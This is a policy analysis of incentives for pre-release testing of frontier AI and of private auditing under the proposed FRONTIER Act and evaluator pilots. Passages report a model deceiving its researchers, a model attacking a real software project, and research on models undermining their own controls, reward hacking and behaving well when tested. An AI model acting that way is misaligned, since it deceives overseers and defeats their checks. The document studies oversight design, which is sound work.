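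Some experimental evidence supports the basic mechanism. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's previous actions, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. But they were playing a simplified game, without a company's lawyers, customers or reputation to consider.

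Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the risk of catastrophe falls if one of three racing companies slows down. When all three race, each uses half its computing for research and the risk is 75%. If one slows to the pace that would be best for the group, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule binding all three would reduce it to 6%, so one company slowing alone achieves about 27% of that reduction. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario, not a measurement. If Gan starts from 25% instead, the difference in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

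Gan's common rule limits the speed of research, whereas vetting does not. The paper applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies promised in September 2026 to adopt internal controls and outside audits. In the model, if all companies raise the share of their computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, they also race harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. Compulsory tests could therefore remove the advantage of skipping tests but leave most of the pressure to be first.

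Test scores can even add to that pressure. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams compete and μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities. An institute can limit this effect by keeping a model's capability scores confidential until its release, when rivals can test it for themselves.

### Deadlines and user fees

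A fixed review deadline limits delays, and user fees can pay for the staff needed to meet it. The United States has used both for drug reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A full application cost a company $100,000 in 1993 and costs $4,600,753 in the 2027 financial year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. In return, the FDA promises to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. It can meet the deadline by issuing a list of deficiencies, so a drug is not approved just because time has run out.

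The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of this decline would have happened anyway. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) studied 662 drugs approved between 1979 and 2002 and found that review times were already falling by 2% a year before the act. It estimates that the act accelerated the decline by 6–7% a year at first, and by 3–4% a year after Congress renewed the act in 1997.

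The act's effect on safety is less clear. Philipson and colleagues found that companies or the FDA withdrew about 2–3% of drugs both before and after the act. They estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access, against an extreme upper limit of 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs. But withdrawal is a crude measure of safety, because a drug with a serious problem often stays on sale with a stronger warning. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted withdrawals and black-box warnings together and found 26.7 per 100 drugs after the act, compared with 21.2 before. Other changes between the two periods could also explain the increase.

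*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA drug approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. An earlier study by Carpenter had reached a similar result. Its corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, showed that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few data errors could change the result, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study's data and found no robust or statistically significant link after correcting errors and allowing for other explanations. Neither side was entirely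 detached, since Carpenter's own findings were in dispute and Nardinelli was an FDA economist.

The evidence from drug reviews supports a deadline for AI testing, as long as testers can extend it for a stated reason. An institute should also publish how many of its reviews end in the last few days before the deadline, since a high number would be an early sign of rushed work.

User fees are harder to transfer. Three fees at the FDA's current rate would exceed CAISI's annual budget. But GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the drug act had reduced the share of money available for the FDA's other work and contributed to heavier workloads and staff departures. An AI institute would also depend on far fewer companies than the FDA does. If five developers supplied most of its income, each would have considerable influence over it. In a voluntary scheme, a fee for each test would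 give developers another reason not to take part. A yearly levy on every developer above a compute threshold, whether or not it takes part, would avoid penalizing volunteers and reduce the institute's dependence on a few companies.

### Safe harbours and pre-emption

A safe harbour gives legal protection to a developer that meets a defined standard. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, includes one. A company has a defence against the state's attorney general if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI. This helps because a test report that records a flaw can become evidence against the company that paid for the test.

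A safe harbour is only as good as the standard companies must meet to qualify for it. If a company can qualify by writing the right policies, it gets the protection without making its models safer, and it has little reason to do more than the minimum. A safe harbour for a frontier model should lapse when the model changes substantially, and it should never cover a fault that the developer knew about and did not fix.

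Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It offers developers a different bargain, in which they accept federal duties in return for a single set of rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes this exchange in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules.

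Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it replaced. Industry groups were also dissatisfied, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so the draft may have offered companies less than its critics feared.

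If pre-emption takes effect on the first day and the federal testing programme takes two years to set up, developers get most of their reward before they have done anything to earn it. The three-year limit helps, because companies that want an extension will need a record to show Congress. But if pre-emption covers every developer, it gives them little reason to join a voluntary scheme, since those that refuse get the same relief. It would work as an incentive only if companies had to complete federal tests before being exempted from overlapping state ones.

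### Exemptions and commercial rewards

Exempting small developers protects the companies that vetting would burden most. A firm with thousands of employees could easily spare ten specialists for six weeks, but they might be half the staff of a start-up. However, like any rule based on company size, an exemption could let a small company with a very capable model escape review. American drug law waives fees for small firms but still requires their drugs to be reviewed. An AI institute could likewise review small developers' models while giving them free tests, secure computing and help with paperwork.

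Early access for trusted partners lets a developer start working with important customers before the public launch. But because the American government helps choose the partners, this reward could become a way of favouring certain companies.

Government contracts are a more direct reward. Levi and colleagues expect that developers that stay out of the order's scheme may have more trouble winning them. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But contracts matter less to a company that earns most of its money from consumers, and a department that badly wants a model may waive its own testing rule. Officials can also use contracts to get things unrelated to testing. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on certain military uses. Developers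 that saw this may prefer not to depend on government customers.

Cheaper insurance would reward testing without officials having to decide which developers to support. Insurers could charge less for models that had passed good tests, as they have long done for buildings with sprinklers. But they have far less experience of losses from frontier AI than from fires, and one flawed model could produce thousands of claims at once. Many would rather avoid the risk, and a discount cannot help a developer that is unable to buy cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude claims about generative AI from general liability policies.

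Mutual recognition saves developers from repeating the same test in several countries. The United States and the European Union already accept many of each other's inspections of drug factories. AISI and CAISI have tested models together, so they could probably agree on shared results for ordinary hacking tasks. Agreement would be harder for tests that use secret intelligence. A developer might also choose whichever country had the easiest tests. Washington's request that new models go to American agencies first shows that recognition also depends on politics.

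### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company run a supervised test of a product under relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started the first one for financial technology in 2015. Firms try a product on a limited number of customers for six months, and a case officer guides them through the regulations.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied the first five groups of firms to enter a regulatory sandbox. The groups entered at different times, which allowed a comparison between firms that had already entered and firms that would enter later. Over the two years after entry, firms raised about $700,000 (15%) more capital, and their probability of raising any capital increased by 50%. In a separate comparison with similar firms that never entered, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with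 60% of the others.

The regulator accepted 118 of 375 applicants, and Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry was not random. Firms might also have postponed fundraising until they got in. But the benefits were largest for small and young firms and for those seeking money from foreign or first-time investors, who know least about a company. This pattern suggests that supervision reassured investors. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found positive spillovers, but neither result shows whether customers were safer.

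AI sandboxes are newer. The EU AI Act originally required each member state to have at least one by 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to extend the deadline. Spain had already chosen 12 projects for its sandbox in 2025. A company that follows the agreed sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act for what happens in the trial, though it must still pay for any damage to others.

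Utah's programme began in 2024 and lets the state agree to relax particular rules for a year, with one possible extension. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew some prescriptions, with doctors checking the first 250 in each class of medicine. Texas created its sandbox in the same act as its safe harbour. Trials can last up to 36 months, and companies must report every quarter, but the state cannot waive the act's bans on harmful uses of AI.

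These programmes suit a company that wants to use AI in a regulated field such as medicine. They offer much less to a frontier developer in the United States, because it faces few federal safety rules that could be relaxed and an extra $700,000 would make little difference to it. Limiting a trial to a few hundred customers also does little to protect against a model that might itself attack outside systems. For frontier models, the most useful feature to copy is the case officer, who could tell a developer early what evidence the testers will want.

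### Large incumbents, China and public trust

Critics of pre-release review argue that it favours large incumbents and gives China an advantage. The first claim resembles the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan. Frontier AI offers little direct evidence for it because compulsory testing before release is still rare. The drug studies do not settle the matter, since they measured the effect of faster reviews, not of having reviews at all. The race model complicates the objection, because Armstrong and colleagues found that having fewer teams usually makes the race safer. A government that wants both competition and safety may therefore have to trade some of one for the other.

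The argument about China has more force in theory, since an American law cannot bind a Chinese developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom but is harder to use across borders, and that the Trump administration is among those who cite the risk of losing ground. The race model can show the effect of a rule that binds only some teams. Suppose there are five teams, μ and *e* are again 1, and the rule holds four teams to complete safety while the fifth chooses its own level. The fifth team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.61, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to get ahead. In this example, both sides of the dispute are right, because the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 23%, but the fifth team wins 59% of the time instead of 20%.

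How much a hold would matter depends on the size of the American lead. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, and 45 days is less than a fifth of that. But Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack only about three months after the first model to do so, and 45 days is about half of that. China also has its own approval process for public chatbots, so a Chinese company would not always be free to release its model during an American hold.

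The evidence that trusted tests raise adoption is suggestive at best. The British sandbox results support the idea that a regulator's attention can make investors more willing to fund small financial firms they don't know. But a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI model is in a different position, and nobody has yet shown that a government test increases a model's sales. A better-supported commercial benefit is that tests find faults while they are still cheap to fix, as OpenAI discovered with ChatGPT Agent.

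### When a developer would volunteer

Let *B* be the total benefit of taking part, after subtracting staff costs. Let *d* be the number of days that vetting adds before launch, *v* the cost of each day, *q* the chance that vetting leads to a damaging leak, and *L* the loss if it does. A developer volunteers when

*B* > *d* × *v* + *q* × *L*.

The following numbers are invented. A 30-day delay would cost a large developer $4 million a day, or $120 million in total. The developer also sees a 0.5% chance of a leak that would cost $10 billion, which adds $50 million in expected costs. It expects $60 million in benefits from government contracts and finding faults early. The costs exceed the benefits by $110 million, so it declines vetting. The table shows how much each change would improve the balance on its own.

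| Change | Effect | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Testers work alongside the developer's own launch preparations | Added delay falls from 30 days to 7 | $92 million |
| Rivals accept the same hold | Each day costs $1 million instead of $4 million | $90 million |
| Testers work in the developer's secure room | Chance of a leak falls to 0.1% | $40 million |
| More government contracts | Extra profit | $30 million |
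| A safe harbour | Halves an expected legal cost of $50 million | $25 million |
| Cheaper insurance | 10% off a $30 million premium | $3 million |
| Pre-emption that covers everyone | None, because refusers benefit too | $0 |

The contracts, safe harbour and insurance discount are together worth $58 million, which is not enough to change the decision. A shorter added delay and a secure room would reduce the costs to $38 million, and the developer would take part without any new reward. The opposite could be true for a start-up with few sales, which might lose only $100,000 a day and so could agree to take part in return for one modest contract. For most large developers, though, an institute would probably do better to start testing earlier and protect secrets well than to ask Congress for more rewards.

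The test also shows a weakness in voluntary schemes. A developer that suspects its model will do badly should expect a smaller *B*, because the findings may embarrass it or lead to a longer delay. The developers that expect the worst results therefore need the largest incentives, and some will refuse any that a government could reasonably offer. Only a legal duty to take part is likely to work for them.

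## Using private auditors alongside the institute

A legal duty to accept testing would give the public institutes more work than they can handle. CAISI's small staff would have to follow several companies whose models change every few weeks. Private auditors could take on part of the job. In the usual proposal, the government sets safety requirements for developers and licenses auditors to check that they are met. The developers pay for the checks, directly or through a charge.

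### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the theoretical case for this arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on a paper they wrote in 2019. They argue that legislators and officials know too little about AI to turn the public's wishes into technical rules. Companies have the knowledge, but if they regulate themselves, nobody makes them answer to the public. In a regulatory market, the government would set the outcomes it wants and require each developer to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete for customers, so they would have a reason to invent better and cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes.

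Competition is the scheme's weak point, because a private regulator can attract customers by being lenient as well as by offering better tests. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent leniency by measuring results and withdrawing licences. That could work well for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough for officials to compare one regulator's customers with another's. It works badly for catastrophes because they are so rare. If five developers went ten years without one (50 company-years), the yearly risk for each company could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. Officials would therefore also have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare them, though less than inventing and running the tests would.

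### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a version of this idea into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It developed from one part of June's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

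The bill has three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. Revenue and spending include those of affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
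| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain an independent verification organization |

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private auditor that the government licenses to check AI developers. In the yearly compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a company has kept the promises in its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. An IVO instead judges whether the framework, the company's management and its safeguards are good enough, and it has to consider models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

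A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. This official could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, which is strange given how capable DeepSeek's V3 was for the computing it used.

### What an IVO would do

A licence applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe fixes, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only if every part of the plan was adequate and the applicant was independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if it stopped being independent, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed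 to make.

The IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to fix, and the IVO would have another seven to state whether the plan was adequate. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Officials could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary would decide. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

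The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The IVO must judge whether the developer has reduced such risks to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

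That standard leaves the hardest question to the auditor. Suppose a model should bring $60 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model passes, although many people would refuse the bet, especially those who would get few of the benefits. The standard also allows more danger from more profitable models. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to choose the outcome and private bodies to work out how to achieve it. A fixed limit on risk, even a rough one, would be closer to their idea and would make two IVOs more likely to reach the same answer.

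The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, only people who suffered death or serious injury, or their representatives, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost its business in a cyberattack would have no claim. Without some protection, few small non-profits would risk applying for a licence, and insurers might refuse to cover them. But this immunity covers ordinary carelessness, so auditors would have almost no incentive to be careful other than the threat of losing their licence. A cap on damages for negligence would be a better compromise.

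Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law at the earliest, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have a year from the first licence to hire one. The bill's ban on new state requirements covering transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks has no such delay. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The ban also has no expiry date, whereas the June draft would have limited pre-emption to three years.

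### Incidents and emergency orders

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

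The last category excludes tests designed to bring out deception, so developers would not have to report every bad result from a conduct test. OpenAI might not have had to report that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive its researchers in internal tests. The bill doesn't define loss of control. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project through an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given it. Lawyers could argue that this wasn't a loss of control because the model never escaped, or that it was because nobody was controlling the model. Rules written after enactment could and should define the term, because a developer with 72 hours to report has little time to argue about what it means.

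If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could order its developer to suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgment and would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order.

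A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

This procedure is fairer than the one Anthropic got in June, when the government's letter gave no specific reasons. Its main flaw is that the Secretary would rule on challenges to the Secretary's own orders, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A developer could lose 45 days of sales without a judge reviewing the facts.

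The bill also makes these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have prevented the June suspension. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found was far from an imminent threat to 50 lives, so the Secretary would have struggled to justify an emergency order. But officials could still have used export controls and given a different reason.

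The House had not voted on the bill by 17 September, when Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described binding safeguards as stalled in Congress at the end of that month. The bill, like the Senate bills, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

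### Evaluators already working inside developers

Private evaluators already test AI models without waiting for Congress to act. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and its *strengthening safety with external testing* lists tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Those evaluators mostly examined models from outside the company. Embedded evaluators work on the company's premises, so they can also talk to staff and see how the company monitors its own models.

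*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, argues for assessing AI developers on site. Some risks depend on how developers use models internally, which tests through an external connection cannot show. Working on site also allows deeper access under tighter security. The paper recommends starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended.

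Anthropic announced the first of the new arrangements on 15 October 2026. Six people from METR received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like". Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

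OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilots. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements with what the FRONTIER Act would require.

| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can remove non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did |
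| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limited access covering training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo publishes its own reports, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce reports to the company and the public, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
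| An IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, for as long as the law applies | The developer must publish the report within 30 days | The developer can redact, but the Under Secretary settles disputes |

Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's task is narrower. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the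 intended task.

The OpenAI pilots offer less than some people expected. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts them with Sam Altman's promise of "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but also finds that the pilots fall short. He accepts that they may satisfy the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment than Altman's pledge of 12 September. GovAI's paper recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, which a six-week visit does not provide. Such a visit could still find serious faults in a set of tests, because reviewing existing tests takes less time than following a model through training.

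METR's work at Anthropic shows that good access does not guarantee an informative report. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment. The company's reason, quoted by METR, was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to train models, if Anthropic had found one, could speed up the race that the assessment was meant to help monitor. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot weigh them.

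Auditors' publication rights have improved, but companies can still restrict what auditors disclose, even without a veto. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their strongest internal models and the models' raw reasoning, and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. By October, METR could also tell readers whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, so readers could see where to be cautious.

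Developers may also want time to fix problems before auditors make them public. This was one of seven principles that OpenAI proposed for outside assessors in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, but much less sense for a finding that the company has too few safety staff, which criminals couldn't exploit.

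### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic's announcement sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing. This funding model leaves METR unusually free of financial pressure, but it could not work for a whole industry, because donors are unlikely to pay for permanent audits of some of the world's richest companies.

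Other evaluators have more complicated interests. Accenture has a large business helping companies adopt Claude, so a harsh verdict on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, took investment from Anthropic in 2025, so an unfavourable Goodfire report on OpenAI would invite suspicion even if accurate. Disclosing these conflicts helps readers judge them but does not remove them.

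In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says outright that it is not. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

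The last argument is the most serious. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them. METR has no such powers and needs the laboratory's permission to stay. The argument about social ties is harder to act on, because only a few hundred people may have the skills for this work, and many of them have studied, lived or worked with people at the laboratories. A rule excluding everyone with such ties would leave the audits to people without the skills to do them. Legal powers don't guarantee an examiner's detachment either. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

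### What auditors learned from Enron

Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen risked losing both kinds of work if it challenged Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

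Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, to choose the auditor. The partner leading an audit must hand over after five years. A company that hires one of its auditor's staff for a senior financial job without a one-year wait loses the firm as its auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, and companies fund the board through a compulsory fee.

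Companies still pay their own auditors after the reforms, and audits still go wrong. In the board's 2023 inspections, 46% of audits had a serious deficiency, usually meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. This overstates the general failure rate because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, but it shows why someone has to check auditors' work.

The FRONTIER Act applies only some of these lessons. It requires rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of IVOs' funding. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs were licensed, whether they could meet demand and whether they were independent of the AI industry, and would recommend changes. But the developer would choose and pay its IVO. The bill forbids paying the yearly compliance auditor based on the result, but does not repeat this rule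 for IVOs. It has no rotation requirement for either, though the Under Secretary could add one.

Letting developers choose their auditor can weaken an audit even when every auditor is honest. Suppose there are five IVOs and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a particular unsafe framework adequate. If the government assigns one at random, the framework has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer can get each one's view in advance and hire the most favourable, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

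| Reform | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | No auditor can count on keeping a client forever, and a new team may notice what the old one missed | The developer still chooses, and each new auditor needs months to learn its systems |
| Pooled fees | Developers pay into a common fund, so a client cannot reward leniency with a higher fee | An auditor can still lose work by being strict if developers choose |
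| Random assignment | Developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right skills, or have a conflict with that developer |

The best evidence for combining these reforms comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran with 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its own environmental auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

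The experiment tested the package as a whole, so it doesn't show which part mattered most. Rechecking would also be harder for AI audits, because the adequacy of a company's safety framework is much harder to measure than smoke. But this probably strengthens the case for random assignment, since a vague standard gives a friendly auditor more room to be generous. A lottery among IVOs with suitable skills and no conflict of interest would work once there were four or five of them. Until then, pooled fees and a ban on selling other services to the same developer are more practical than rotation, which would only pass the same few clients around the same few firms.

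### The auditor clause in the White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for leaving out who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers could still mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

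Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, as the article discloses. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside reviews of auditors' quality, with accreditation where appropriate. Such requirements would bring business to firms like hers and might exclude a group such as METR, which is good at testing models but is not a conventional audit firm. Still, she describes the gap correctly, and she concedes that experience with audits does not qualify a firm to judge every aspect of an AI system. She also warns that small developers will be left out if assessments cost too much.

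It would be sensible to license procedural audits and technical evaluations separately. Accountants and security auditors know how to check whether a company follows its procedures and keeps honest records, while technical evaluators know how to find a jailbreak or recognise a model that is behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of its assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the result, so one team could include both kinds of expert.

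### How much assurance an audit provides

Readers learn little from a label such as "independently audited" unless they know how deep the audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require auditors to have more access to non-public information and to rely less on the company's word.

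By that measure, the six-week Transluce pilot ranks near the bottom. METR's arrangement at Anthropic goes further because METR's staff see much more of the company, but Anthropic still supplies the equipment, controls access and could end the relationship. No current arrangement is close to the fourth level. Reaching it would require evidence that the developer cannot easily fake, such as tamper-resistant records of how it uses its computers, and legal protection for employees who tell the auditor that something is missing.

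The higher levels are also more intrusive and expensive, so governments should match the level to the danger. A developer of an ordinary customer-service model hardly needs a permanent team of auditors, but a company that uses its own models to do much of its AI research needs one, because its riskiest decisions may come months before any release.

### What to leave to the government

Only a government can force an unwilling developer to give inspectors access, stop a release, or decide how much risk the public should bear. A government also will not share most of its intelligence about possible attackers with a dozen private firms, so its own institute should keep testing for the most sensitive weapons and hacking threats. The FRONTIER Act does not require IVOs to work with CAISI, so an IVO could approve a company's protections against biological weapons without knowing that CAISI had got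 past them. A short classified warning from CAISI to IVO staff with security clearance would largely solve this problem.

Private auditors have some advantages over a national institute. They can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, hire quickly, and keep staff in a developer's offices all year. They can audit a company's operations in several countries, which a national institute often cannot, and a developer may show them secrets that it would hesitate to give a government. Several auditors using different methods may also find more problems than a single institute using its preferred tests. A change of president would not by itself replace their leadership, as it could at CAISI.

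The institute should also repeat some of the IVOs' assessments. If five very large developers each receive two IVO reports a year, repeating one of the ten assessments at random would give each a 10% chance of being checked. Suppose an IVO could gain $5 million in future fees by passing a bad framework, and would lose $50 million if it lost its licence. A 10% chance of being checked would be just enough to offset the gain, provided that the check always found the fault. If checks found only half of such faults, the institute would need to repeat two assessments a year. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it does not require any or give the institute money to do them.

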